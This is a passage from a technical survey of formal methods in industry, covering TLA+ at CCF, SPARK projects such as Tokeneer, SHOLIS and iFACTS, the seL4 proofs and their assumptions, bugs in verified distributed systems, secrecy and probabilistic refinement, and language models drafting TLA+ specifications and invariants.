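The team reports six serious bugs in the protocol, five of which threatened safety and one progress, and fixed them before they affected users. They found one of the bugs through a small mismatch between the specification and the code. Leaders keep a record of how much of the log each follower has. In the specification, a negative reply from a follower left this record unchanged, but the code could lower it. The team changed one line of the specification to match the code, and simulation found a sequence of 34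 states that led to a safety violation. They turned the sequence into a test, which confirmed the bug in the code.

CCF was already in production and had extensive tests, so ordinary testing had missed these bugs. Existing tests triggered one of them, but their assertions were too weak to detect it. In another case, a repair that passed every test introduced a new safety violation, which simulation found months later. Howard and colleagues do not estimate how many bugs they would have found by putting the same effort into more tests. Trace validation covers only the runs that the tests produce, so it supports, but does not prove, the claim that the code agrees with the design.

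### IronFleet's proof down to code

IronFleet, a Microsoft Research project published in 2015, produced two distributed systems with verified code, a Paxos-based library for replicating a service across machines and a key-value store that divides its data among machines. Its developers used refinement in the style of TLA+ to connect each specification to a protocol, and the protocol to an implementation in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The proofs covered liveness as well as safety.

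IronFleet took about 3.7 person-years and produced roughly 40,000 lines of proof for 5,000 lines of code. The proof applies to every execution that meets its assumptions, whereas CCF's logs cover only test runs. Researchers later found bugs in IronFleet outside the proved code. However, IronFleet's developers wrote the code to be verified from the beginning. Howard and colleagues rejected this approach for CCF because they did not want to rewrite an existing system and knew of no use of IronFleet outside research.

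Model checking and trace validation are a reasonable choice for an existing product that changes every week. Model checking found design errors with an amount of work that was practical for a product team, and trace validation kept the specification close to the code. A full proof makes more sense for a small component that rarely changes and whose failure would be very expensive.

### Language models writing TLA+

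Writing a TLA+ specification still takes skill, and researchers have tested whether language models can do it from an English description. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 specifications that TLC can check over all their reachable states and another 897 that are known only to parse. It uses TLC to test whether a model's output has the required properties, while earlier benchmarks often graded output by whether it parsed or resembled a reference answer.

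The strongest model produced correct specifications 16% of the time, or 26% when the prompt included the interface names, so some failures probably came from naming rather than logic. Open models were correct at most 1% of the time. All the models produced valid TLA+ far more often than correct TLA+, and they did much worse on harder problems.

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested models including Qwen3 and Llama 3.3. Their specifications for some simple state machines parsed every time, but some more complex specifications never did. Larger models and models specialised in code were not reliably better. The study suggests that heavy training on Python, C and Java teaches models habits that conflict with TLA+'s grammar. The Qwen and Llama models date from 2024 and 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models now available.

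A specification that passes TLC still needs review because, as with over-strong guards in Event-B, it may satisfy its invariants by doing nothing. An engineer can catch this by adding liveness properties or by using TLC to check that the system can reach a state it should reach.

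## Aerospace, air traffic and security software

Amazon and Microsoft used formal designs to find errors but relied on tests to keep the code consistent with those designs. The British company Praxis, now owned by Capgemini, went further and proved properties of both the specification and the code. It called its process "correctness by construction", using the term more loosely than Morgan or Back would. Its engineers wrote a formal specification, moved towards code in small steps and checked each step immediately, but they did not derive every line by refinement laws.

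### The Praxis process

The reasoning behind the process was economic. Hall, one of its developers, argues that removing defects early is cheap, and that testing can then be used to confirm that the software works rather than to debug it.

*Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) describes how one project went from English requirements to tested code. The team wrote about 100 pages of Z from the requirements, then a more detailed Z design that settled choices the first document had left open, such as which of several possible actions takes priority. They then planned the modules, wrote the code and tested the whole system. One of their principles was to check each property by the most suitable method, whether proof, review or test.

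The code was in SPARK, a subset of the programming language Ada. The original SPARK left out pointers, recursion and other features that make programs hard to analyse, and added contracts that state what each procedure may read, change and assume. In current SPARK, the Enter operation for the eight-block track could look like this:

```
type Block  is range 1 .. 8;
type Blocks is array (Block) of Boolean;
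Occ : Blocks := (others => False);

procedure Enter (B : Block) with
  Global => (In_Out => Occ),
  Pre    => not Occ (B),
  Post   => Occ = (Occ'Old with delta B => True);
```

The Global line limits Enter to one variable outside the procedure, Occ. The postcondition requires the new array to equal the old one with position B set to True. The body is the single assignment Occ (B) := True. A tool checks it by working backwards from the postcondition, much as in Dijkstra's calculus.

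SPARK's tools offer three kinds of check. Flow analysis finds uninitialised variables and unintended dependencies between data. Proof of the absence of run-time errors rules out failures such as overflow, division by zero and out-of-bounds array indices. It needs few contracts. Functional proof shows that a procedure meets its postcondition. The early tools proved only partial correctness, so engineers had to argue separately that loops terminate.

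Unlike B, the process has a gap between the specification and the code, because an engineer read the Z and wrote the SPARK contract by hand, and no prover checked that the two matched. King, Hammond and colleagues (2000), in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, concede that this step could be seen as a weak link, but report that the team detected very few errors there.

### SHOLIS: proof compared with testing

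King and colleagues described SHOLIS, a system that shows a ship's crew whether a helicopter can safely take off or land. It compares sensor readings with the limits for each type of helicopter and raises an alarm when conditions exceed them. Praxis wrote the software for the Ministry of Defence, whose standard required formal methods. In 2000 the system still had to be evaluated before the Royal Navy could use it.

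The project took 19 person-years. Engineers wrote roughly 150 proofs about the Z documents, mostly by hand, and the SPARK tools generated about 9,000 proof obligations for the code. About 3,100 of these concerned functions and safety properties, and the rest concerned run-time errors. The tools discharged about 76% of the 9,000 automatically. The team proved functional correctness only for the safety-critical code, but proved the absence of run-time errors for all the code, because a crash anywhere could stop the critical functions.

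An earlier account, King, Hammond and colleagues (1999), in *The Value of Verification*, breaks down the faults and the effort by phase. The last column below divides one by the other:

| Checking phase | Share of faults found | Share of effort | Faults relative to effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z proof | 16% | 2.5% | 6.4 |
| Unit test | 16% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Integration test | 1% | 1% | 1.0 |
| Code proof | 5.5% | 4% | 1.4 |
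| System validation test | 21.5% | 9.5% | 2.3 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.3 |

For the same effort, Z proof found ten times as many faults as unit testing. Proof had the advantage of coming before testing, although two teams had already reviewed the specification. The faults it found were of the kinds that precondition calculations expose. Of the 32 that the 2000 paper classifies, 11 were contradictions within an operation and seven were missing cases. In six others, the calculated precondition was as expected, but the engineer noticed while working through the proof that the operation did the wrong thing.

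A second comparison partly removes the advantage of looking for faults first. While the provers worked on the Z specification, an independent team wrote about 300 pages of test cases from the same document. With similar effort, the provers found 50 faults in the specification and the test writers found four. The difference is large, but the comparison is not quite fair because the test writers' main job was to produce tests.

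The results for code proof are harder to interpret because much of the unit testing had already finished. The team sampled faults found by unit testing and confirmed that proof would have caught them too if it had come first. The exceptions were faults in two critical fixed-point calculations, which testing found but the proof tools could not reason about precisely because of rounding. Code proof revealed a path through the program that broke a safety invariant, and a developer then reproduced the failure by pressing a few buttons on the test installation.

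### The certification authority and the C-130J

Anthony Hall and Roderick Chapman described a larger commercial system, the certification authority for the smartcard operating system MULTOS, in *Correctness by Construction* (2002). The authority issued the digital certificates that control which applications a card accepts. Praxis specified the system in Z and wrote the security-critical core in SPARK, with ordinary Ada for the infrastructure and C++ for the user interface. The system had about 100,000 lines of code and took about 3,500 person-days, or 28 lines a day. Users found four faults in the first year, a rate of 0.04 per thousand lines. Only about 30% of the code was SPARK, so the specification, design and testing must also have contributed to the low fault rate.

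Lockheed also used SPARK, in the 1990s, for the mission computer of the C-130J Hercules, a military transport aircraft. Its engineers wrote requirements as tables and turned these into SPARK postconditions. They reported that coding was nearly as fast as usual for Ada, that typical developers did not need an unusual amount of training, and that testing for the US aviation authority cost less than a fifth of the industry norm. They did not publish a comparable project to support that norm.

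Britain's Ministry of Defence commissioned an analysis of the aircraft's software after it was certified. Peter Amey of Praxis reported in 2002 that the SPARK code had about a tenth as many remaining errors as the ordinary Ada, which had about a tenth as many as the C. Different suppliers had written different subsystems, so the language was not the only difference, but the reviewers applied the same procedure to all of the code.

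### Tokeneer and its five defects

The US National Security Agency commissioned Tokeneer to find out whether software could meet demanding security standards at a reasonable cost. The program controls the door to a secure room by checking a smartcard and a fingerprint. It was a demonstration that used simulated card readers and doors, and it did not go through a full security evaluation.

Three people working part-time for a year produced 9,939 lines of core code in 260 person-days. Another company, SPRE, simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks. It found no critical or major failures, and the two minor ones within the scope of the trial were omissions from the user manual. Barnes and colleagues therefore reported zero defects and 38 lines of code per person-day.

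That productivity figure is too high because SPRE did much of the testing and the total excludes its time. System testing took 4% of the recorded effort, but Barnes and colleagues say 25% is more usual at Praxis. With testing at 25% of the effort, the total would be about 333 days and productivity about 30 lines a day.

The claim of zero defects lasted until the NSA released the project's files in 2008. Engineers preparing the release found a proof obligation that nobody had discharged. As AdaCore's *Gem #73* (2009) explains, the program read a duration from a file, multiplied it by ten and checked that the result was in range. A value of 1,000,000,000 overflows during the multiplication, before the check. A security officer could therefore crash the program with a bad configuration file, possibly while the door was unlocked. The original team had left overflow out of the proof because the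 tools of the time handled it poorly.

Soon after the release, Spinellis found another error in less than an hour's reading and reported it in *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008). A flag was supposed to record any fault in maintaining the audit log. When the program deleted a log file, it combined the old flag and the new result with "and" where it needed "or". A successful deletion therefore erased the record of an earlier fault, and a failed deletion went unrecorded if it was the first fault. Setting a Boolean variable to the wrong value cannot cause a run-time error, so only a functional contract for the flag could have exposed the mistake.

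Analysis tools found three more defects in 2009. The first was a test of the wrong variable, probably a copy-and-paste error. The second was a function that ignored its parameter and used another value, which had no effect because the only call happened to pass that same value. The engineers had hidden this code from the SPARK tools because it used an unsupported feature. The third was a branch that could never run.

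Tokeneer's five defects in 9,939 lines amount to 0.5 per thousand lines, while Hall claims fewer than 0.1 for the process in general. The comparison is unfair if his figure counts only faults that users notice, because tools or readers found all five of Tokeneer's. The code is very good by either measure.

Researchers who tested Tokeneer against its requirements found nine further anomalies. In one scenario, a security officer tries to load new settings from a faulty disk, and the system falls back on its defaults. For the one setting the officer wanted to change, the default happens to match the new value, so the officer thinks the update has worked. But the default closing time is an hour later, so the door admits somebody after hours.

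AdaCore, which develops SPARK's current tools, has since translated the program into SPARK 2014. According to AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018), a few changes reduced the number of unproved checks from 234 to 39, and engineers justified the remaining 39 by hand. Most of these concerned the length of short strings. The tools also caught all four security flaws that AdaCore planted, but this is weak evidence because the vendor chose its own test cases.

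### iFACTS and SPARK today

The largest of these systems is iFACTS, which helps air traffic controllers at Swanwick manage flights over England and Wales. It predicts the paths of aircraft and warns of possible conflicts up to 15 minutes ahead. Chapman writes in *Going Large with Formal Methods on iFACTS* that requirements work began in April 2005 and full operation began in December 2011.

The Z specification runs to more than 4,000 pages. At most 12 people worked on it at a time, while the implementation team reached 130 at four sites. Praxis trained 57 engineers to read Z and 11 to write it. Readers took a three-day course and were reasonably fluent after a week on the job, while writers needed three months. Some air traffic controllers also learned to read Z so they could review the specification.

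The SPARK and Ada code has about 250,000 lines of declarations and statements. The tools generated 152,927 proof obligations and discharged 98.76% automatically. Another 1,701 needed extra lemmas from engineers, and people reviewed the remaining 200. Programmers could not submit code until all its obligations were discharged. The tools stored earlier results and ran proofs in parallel, so they could reproduce the whole proof in under 15 minutes.

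In *systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 5* (2015), Chapman explained that these proofs show the program to be type safe, meaning that it has no crashes or undefined behaviour. They do not show that the code implements the 4,000 pages of Z, which depends instead on reviews and on tests that engineers designed from the specification. iFACTS is therefore good evidence that a large team can work from a formal specification and prove the absence of run-time errors, but it provides little evidence about full refinement at that size.

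SPARK has since become easier to use. In older versions, engineers had to read raw proof obligations, and most companies found this took too much expertise. Contracts are now ordinary code that programmers can run and debug, and a failed proof can come with a counterexample. The language also supports pointers under an ownership rule like Rust's. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* (Chapman, Dross and colleagues, 2024) describes how a project can choose its level of assurance, from the absence of basic defects to full functional correctness. By 2024 users included the chip maker NVIDIA, which proves some of its critical software in SPARK.

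### Refinement studies for spacecraft and aircraft

Aerospace has fewer documented uses of refinement in the stricter sense, and most of the published examples are studies. The best-known space example concerns BepiColombo, the European and Japanese mission to Mercury launched in 2018. DEPLOY, a European research project that included Space Systems Finland, used Event-B to model the software for two of the spacecraft's X-ray instruments.

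The abstract model represents the handling of a command from Earth as a few events, in which the software receives the command, checks it and replies. Refinements split the check into a format check and a content check, and separate commands for the central software from those for a particular instrument. The researchers then divided the model into a central part and an instrument part. This work produced models of the design, but it does not show that the code on the spacecraft was produced by refinement.

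The landing gear problem, which Frédéric Boniol and Virginie Wiels set for a 2014 conference, serves mainly to compare methods. The controller must open the doors, lower the wheels and close the doors again within 15 seconds of the pilot pushing the lever down. Event-B handles the order of events well, since the guard for moving the wheels can require the doors to be open. But it has no built-in notion of time, so modellers had to add a clock variable and events to advance it.

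The 2023 problem was an arrival manager, a program that proposes a landing schedule. Both the program and the controller can change the schedule, but landings must stay at least three minutes apart. An Event-B proof can cover the controller's changes as well as the program's, but it cannot show whether a busy controller notices that the program has rearranged the schedule.

Eric Verhulst and colleagues used TLA+ to develop OpenComRTOS, a small operating system kernel for embedded computers. The finished product was a redesign of their earlier kernel, Virtuoso, with about a tenth as much code. They attributed the reduction to the abstraction that TLA+ requires, though a team that rewrites its own system also benefits from hindsight. The Rosetta comet probe carried Virtuoso, so the probe's success is not evidence for TLA+.

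### What a proof can replace under DO-178C

Makers of aircraft software usually have to satisfy DO-178C, a 2011 standard that does not cover ground systems such as iFACTS. It requires them to test every requirement and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. This testing is expensive, so formal methods are most attractive where they make some of it unnecessary.

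DO-333, the formal methods supplement, allows a proof to replace many reviews and some tests. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The developer must justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the developer also needs evidence that the compiler preserves the property. Where a proof replaces tests, the developer must replace test coverage with other evidence, such as evidence that the requirements are complete and that the program contains no unintended code. Some tests on the real hardware are always necessary.

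Moy and Ledinot report in *Testing or Formal Verification* that Dassault-Aviation and Airbus applied this guidance in conditions close to production and found it cost-effective. The savings came mainly from maintenance, because developers repeat the same checks after each change. Replacing tests with proof still requires an argument that the proof covers what the tests would have covered, and Galloway and Paige offer a template for one in *Proof VS Testing in the Context of Safety Standards*. The argument is necessary because a project that had dropped all unit tests in favour of code proof could have missed the rounding errors in SHOLIS.

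SCADE, a design tool that aircraft makers use for control software, offers another kind of assurance during construction. An engineer draws block diagrams and state machines with a precise meaning, and a generator turns them into C. The supplier has qualified the generator by giving certification authorities evidence that it is reliable enough for the most critical software. Developers therefore do not have to review the generated code against the diagrams and can skip much of the low-level testing.

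Unlike SCADE's qualification, Atelier B's certification excluded code generation. SCADE's qualification rests largely on a disciplined development process and extensive tests of the tool, rather than on a mathematical proof of each translation. The qualification does not cover mistakes in the diagram, which a team has to find separately by testing the diagram or proving properties of it.

### How much the project figures prove

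The published figures look comparable but measure different things:

| System | Size | Effort | Defects or faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification authority | About 100,000 lines in several languages | About 3,500 person-days | Four faults in the first year of use |
| SHOLIS | 27,000 lines of Ada declarations and statements | 19 person-years | 330 faults during development |
| Tokeneer core | 9,939 lines | 260 person-days, including support software | None in reliability tests; five found later by analysis |
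| iFACTS | 250,000 lines of declarations and statements | Up to 130 implementers | Chapman gives no figure |

A program's size depends on what one counts. SHOLIS has 27,000 lines, or 133,000 with annotations, comments and blank lines. At 220 working days a year, productivity on the project was about six lines a day by the first count and 32 by the second. Spinellis objects that repetitive code inflates the figure for Tokeneer, where the programmers listed 17 nearly identical file names by hand instead of generating them.

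The definition of a fault also varies. In 1999, King and colleagues counted any error that required a change, including clerical ones. In 2000, they counted only errors that could have led to a fault in the delivered system. Z proof was the most efficient phase under both definitions, which is reassuring, but they had not analysed how serious the faults were.

None of these projects had a control group, and King and colleagues say that theirs was a commercial development rather than an experiment. The controlled studies of CorC, by contrast, used tasks of only a few lines. Praxis also had a strong incentive to publish its successes, and Chapman wrote or co-wrote the main accounts of all four systems in the table.

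The teams were also unusual. The four engineers who did the proofs for SHOLIS had several years' experience with formal methods. Barnes and colleagues ask whether anybody outside Praxis could follow the process, and warn of a steep learning curve. iFACTS partly resolves this doubt, since most of its engineers only had to read Z and use the tools, but Praxis still led the work.

In 1997, in one of the few independent assessments, Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton examined an earlier air traffic system by Praxis. They found that the code was simple and reliable, but could not attribute this to formal design alone, because Praxis had also tested each unit thoroughly. Hall similarly concludes that formal methods can bring considerable benefits, but that adopting them does not do so automatically.

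The comparison of phases within SHOLIS is more persuasive than the defect rates, because all its figures come from the same company, system and record-keeping. It supports proving properties of a specification before writing code, which took about 0.5 of the project's 19 person-years. The case for proving the absence of run-time errors is also strong, since iFACTS did it on a large scale with little manual work. The figures are not good enough to estimate how much a full refinement from specification to code would save.

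## What a completed refinement proof leaves open

A customer or regulator deciding whether to accept a finished development needs to know what its proof covers. Every refinement proof shows that an implementation refines its specification if certain assumptions hold. A system with a valid proof can therefore still fail because an assumption is false, the specification omits something users need, or users need a property, such as secrecy, that refinement does not preserve.

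Contradictory assumptions make any theorem provable, so it helps to check first that the assumptions are consistent. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) repeats an example in which a language model had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. A reviewer can rule this out by asking for one concrete case that satisfies all the assumptions at once.

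### The seL4 kernel

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to apply to the running system, including the specification, the assumptions, the tools and the hardware. The best-documented example is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating system kernel kept as small as possible. A kernel runs in the processor's most privileged mode, so a fault in it can damage every other program. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code refines an abstract specification. The chain has three levels, and the scheduler, which decides which thread (a running task) gets the processor next, shows how they differ:

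| Level | Size | Scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | Picks any thread that is ready, or the idle thread |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines | Searches queues in order of priority |
| C code | 8,700 lines | Implements the queues with pointers |

The two specifications are written in the language of Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The team used forward simulation to prove that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

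A tool generated the executable specification from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. Nobody has to trust this translation, because the proof is about the generated specification and the prototype is not part of the product. The translation of the C code into Isabelle, however, must be right, because a mistake there would mean the team had proved a different program correct.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, including nine for general tools and libraries. The first refinement took eight person-years and the second less than three. About 80% of the work on the first refinement went into invariants, such as the rule that if a permission to reply to a thread exists, that thread must be waiting for a reply. Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest,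 and verification found another 144.

The effort needed to keep the proof up to date depends on how many invariants a change affects. One new system call took a day to write and less than a person-week to prove. A new kind of reply permission changed under 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, because it broke invariants that other parts of the kernel relied on. A supplier under pressure may therefore deliver a newer version than the one it proved.

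### What seL4 still assumes

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the remaining trusted base:

| Part | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors are correct |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in a correct initial state |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts |
| Caches and address translation | The assembly code manages them correctly, without affecting the kernel's behaviour |
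| Kernel memory | The team found all the conditions under which memory behaves normally while the kernel runs |
| Devices that access memory directly | They are absent or never overwrite the kernel |
| Prover | Isabelle checks this proof correctly, and its logic is consistent |

The 2009 proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a further proof, which took two person-years, that the machine code refines the C. This proof removes the need to trust the compiler and linker, but only on some processor architectures and with the right compiler settings, and it relies on additional automatic provers.

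Another later proof covered a hand-optimised route for passing messages between programs. The proof took five person-months and uncovered a few defects in unusual cases. Fixing them increased the time per message from 224 to 259 processor cycles, and later optimisation reduced it to 227. Performance figures for unverified code can thus be misleadingly good, partly because the code omits necessary checks.

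The team also proved integrity, meaning that no program can change data without permission. The proof took 7.4 person-months, because the team worked on the abstract specification and used refinement to extend the result to the C code. They estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken about ten times as long. However, integrity depends on starting with the right permissions. By 2014 the team had verified the design of a program that sets these up, but not its C code.

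The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. Small defects have been found in every unverified part, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers, and others in configurations without a proof, such as the multicore version. This is the developers' own record, but they have little reason to exaggerate the defects outside the proof, and independent researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that downloading seL4 does not guarantee a verified kernel, because not every configuration has been proved.

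### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet and two other research prototypes, Verdi and Chapar. Verdi keeps copies of a service consistent across several servers. Chapar stores data on several servers and guarantees causal consistency, so a client that sees an effect can also see its cause.

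The researchers read the code and documentation, looked for assumptions that might be false, and tested them. One of their tools duplicated and reordered network packets and made file operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They spent more than eight months searching, including specifically for mistakes in the distributed protocols, and found 16 bugs:

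| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface between verified code and the operating system | 11 | Verdi erased its old disk snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash could lose data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require a repeated request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool overlooked a crash of the prover and reported success |

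The study found no bugs in the protocols. Nine of the 11 interface bugs could make a server crash or hang. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no interface bugs.

Chapar shows that a system with a valid proof can still fail if the proof rests on a false assumption. Its algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite newer data, so a client might see a reply but not the request that prompted it.

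IronFleet's code detected repeated requests, so the fault in its specification did not affect the running system. But when the researchers disabled this detection by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this guarantee. That is a fair answer about the theorem, but a bank that relied on it could still process a payment twice.

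The tool failure was more alarming because it let any program pass, even one that asserted "false". Incompatible libraries made the prover crash, but the build tool read only the first message, which reported no errors.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy, since a verified component can violate a proved property only if the code contains an error and the specification or verifier contains a matching one. They sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, but they advise against comparing the totals directly because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the results are a good guide to where testing is most useful. The interfaces, specifications and auxiliary tools usually came to a few hundred lines, and a test kit aimed at them detected 13 of the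 16 bugs.

### A correct refinement that reveals a secret

A system can also fail even when every assumption is true. Suppose h is a secret number from 0 to 3, and the specification lets a program output any number v from 0 to 3. The program v := h refines this specification because its output is always in the permitted range. But it reveals the secret to anyone who sees v and knows the program.

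Refinement may not preserve secrecy, because it preserves properties of individual runs, while secrecy depends on comparing runs. A trace records one run, and a trace property is a condition that every run must satisfy, such as "v is between 0 and 3". In the cases a specification covers, refinement can only remove runs, so the remaining runs still satisfy the condition. The same argument applies to liveness if refinement compares whole infinite runs, as in TLA+.

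For the output v to reveal nothing about the secret h, every output that is possible with one value of h must be possible with the others. The specification allows 16 combinations of h and v, while the program allows only the four in which they are equal. Someone who sees v = 2 can rule out h = 0, because the program has removed the run with h = 0 and v = 2. This secrecy requirement is a hyperproperty, which is a condition on the whole set of runs. Some hyperproperties do survive refinement, such as the requirement that any two runs with the same public inputs give the same output, since removing runs cannot create a pair that disagrees.

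The seL4 team therefore chose a form of confidentiality that survives refinement. It forbids the specification from leaving open any choice whose result a user could see, because the implementer might make that choice depend on a secret. For example, the team had to replace "pick any thread" with a fixed rotation between isolated groups of programs. Removing these choices and repairing the earlier proofs took 18.5 person-months, almost as much as the 20.4 spent on the confidentiality proofs. The theorem also requires the system to disable all interrupts except the timer's.

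### Morgan's remedy

Morgan (2006), in *The Shadow Knows*, keeps nondeterministic specifications and makes refinement stricter instead. He adds a set H, called the shadow, which contains every value the secret could still have, given what an observer has seen. One final state refines another only if v and h are the same in both and H is the same or larger. If the secret is 2, and the observer at first knows only that it is between 0 and 3, the results are:

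| Program | Final v | Final H |
|---|---|---|
| Choose v from 0 to 3 | Any of the four | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
| v := h mod 2 | 0 | {0, 2} |
| v := h | 2 | {2} |
| v := h; v := 0 | 0 | {2} |

The program v := h no longer refines the first one, because {2} is smaller than {0, 1, 2, 3}.

In the last row, overwriting v does not restore secrecy, since Morgan assumes that the observer remembers earlier values. He shows that any practical theory of refinement has to assume this. Suppose we add "choose v from 0 to 3" to the end of v := h; v := 0. This makes v := 0 redundant, so we can delete it. We can then refine the final choice to "leave v as it is", which is one of the permitted results. This leaves v := h, which reveals the secret. These steps are all ordinary refinements that do not mention h, so if they preserve secrecy, the original program must have revealed the secret already.

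A similar argument shows that the observer must be able to see which branch of a program runs. A choice between the statements h := 0 and h := 1 therefore reveals h, while a single statement that sets h to either value does not.

Morgan used the stricter rules to derive the Dining Cryptographers protocol, in which a group finds out whether one of its members paid for dinner without learning who. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) adds a derivation of Rivest's protocol for oblivious transfer, which lets a receiver obtain one of two messages without the sender learning which. Both protocols are small, but they show that the rules still allow real developments. Hoang and McIver later built the method into Rodin, the Event-B tool, and tried it on small examples in which several parties compute a joint result from private data.

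*On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* reports that developers cannot always refine two consecutive parts of a program separately when they combine information-flow-aware refinement with general changes of data representation. This makes larger developments harder. To solve this, the paper proposes preconditions and postconditions that compare pairs of runs.

The shadow also records only which secrets are possible, not how likely each one is. If an output makes h = 2 almost certain but does not rule out the other three values, H still contains all four. McIver (2009) describes the shadow model as an abstraction of a probabilistic one.

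### Probability, time and memory

Suppose a lottery must draw each number from 0 to 3 with equal probability. A specification that merely permits all four numbers is not enough, because a program that always draws 3 refines it. Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan extended the weakest precondition to handle such requirements. In place of a condition Q, they use a function f that assigns a non-negative number to each final state, and wp(S, f) is the lowest expected value of f that S can produce. If a program runs S with probability p and T otherwise, the result is

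p × wp(S, f) + (1 − p) × wp(T, f).

For a nondeterministic choice between S and T, the value of wp for f is the smaller of wp(S, f) and wp(T, f), since no one knows which program will run. T refines S if wp(S, f) ≤ wp(T, f) for every f.

Let f be 1 if the lottery draws 0, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of f is 1/4 for the fair lottery and 0 for the program that always draws 3, so that program does not refine the fair lottery. The fair lottery does refine the nondeterministic one, because an average is never below the minimum.

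If a specification fixes every probability exactly and always terminates, it leaves the implementer no freedom, because making one result more likely makes another less likely. A useful specification therefore sets a bound, such as "correct with probability at least 0.99", so that a program that is correct with probability 0.999 refines it. Feng and Zhou find a related effect in quantum programs, where a refinement order based on yes-or-no properties allows replacements that an order based on quantitative properties rules out.

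Refinement also does not cover speed, so the seL4 team analysed the machine code separately to find the longest possible delay before the kernel responds to an interrupt. Their safe upper bound was 481 microseconds, and the longest delay they observed was 95. The gap is large partly because processor manuals often give a range of times for an instruction, and a safe analysis must assume the slowest. Timing can also reveal secrets, for example if a calculation takes longer for some values of h. The confidentiality proof does not cover such leaks because its models contain no clock.

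Code generated from a verified program can still run out of memory. In Verdi, one such function called itself once for each log entry that a recovering server had missed. When a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the function overflowed the stack and crashed the leader. The proof did not cover stack use. Developers can include time or memory in a model and prove limits on them, but the proof then depends on accurate figures for how much the real machine uses.

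### Retrenchment

Some reasonable programs do not refine their specifications. Suppose a specification adds exactly 1/3 to a total at each step, while the program stores two decimal places and adds 0.33. If the coupling invariant requires equal totals, it fails at the first step. If it allows a difference of up to 0.01, it holds for three steps, when the totals are 1 and 0.99, but fails at the fourth. Floating-point numbers, which approximate real numbers with a limited number of digits, cause the same problem with smaller errors.

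Richard Banach and Michael Poppleton proposed retrenchment for such cases in the late 1990s. It weakens the correctness condition for forward simulation, which in simplified form becomes

R ∧ W ∧ COp ⇒ ∃ A′ • AOp ∧ (R′ ∨ C).

Here R is the coupling invariant. W, the within relation, limits the states and inputs to which the claim applies, and might exclude totals too large to store. C, the concession, describes what may hold after the operation if R′ does not. In the example, R can allow a difference of 0.01 and C a difference of 0.014, since one step adds only about 0.0033 to the error.

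With retrenchment, the proof no longer covers a whole run. In an ordinary refinement, each step restores R, so the next step can rely on it. A retrenched step may end with only C true, and the condition above does not apply to a step that starts there. After 300 steps the totals are 100 and 99, although the developer has discharged every obligation. A developer also cannot safely put a retrenched part into a larger program without checking how that program handles the concession.

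Retrenchment is useful for recording exactly where a design departs from an ideal specification. For a final guarantee, putting the permitted error into the specification is usually better. In the example, the error after n steps is n/300. If the specification allows that error and limits the number of steps to 30, ordinary refinement works again and guarantees that the total is never off by more than 0.1.

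### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can ask for the following before accepting a proved system:

| Request | Failure that prompts it |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the proof covers the delivered version and configuration | Defects in unverified versions of seL4 |
| A concrete case that satisfies all the assumptions | The false claim about 3ˣ = 5 |
| Tests of every assumption about networks, disks and hardware | Chapar's duplicated packets |
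| A trial in which someone removes a required feature and the proof fails | IronFleet's repeated requests |
| A trial in which the build tools reject a false program | IronFleet's crashed prover |
| A list of what each observer may see and must not learn | The program that outputs its secret |
| Explicit bounds on any probabilities that matter | The lottery that always draws 3 |
| Separate evidence about time and memory | Verdi's crash during recovery |
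| A bound on numerical error over a whole run | The total that is off by 1 after 300 steps |

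## Refinement steps proposed by language models

The hard part of most hand derivations is choosing an invariant, a case split or a coupling invariant. Checking the choice is largely mechanical. Since 2024, researchers have built tools in which a language model makes these choices and a prover checks them.

Suppose such a tool is deriving the integer square root program and needs a loop invariant. If the model omits the upper bound q² > N, the prover cannot discharge the obligation that failed in the earlier example, and it finds a counterexample. The tool sends the counterexample to the model, which proposes another invariant. After several failures, the tool undoes the previous step and requests a different one. A bad proposal wastes time but cannot make the tool accept a wrong program.

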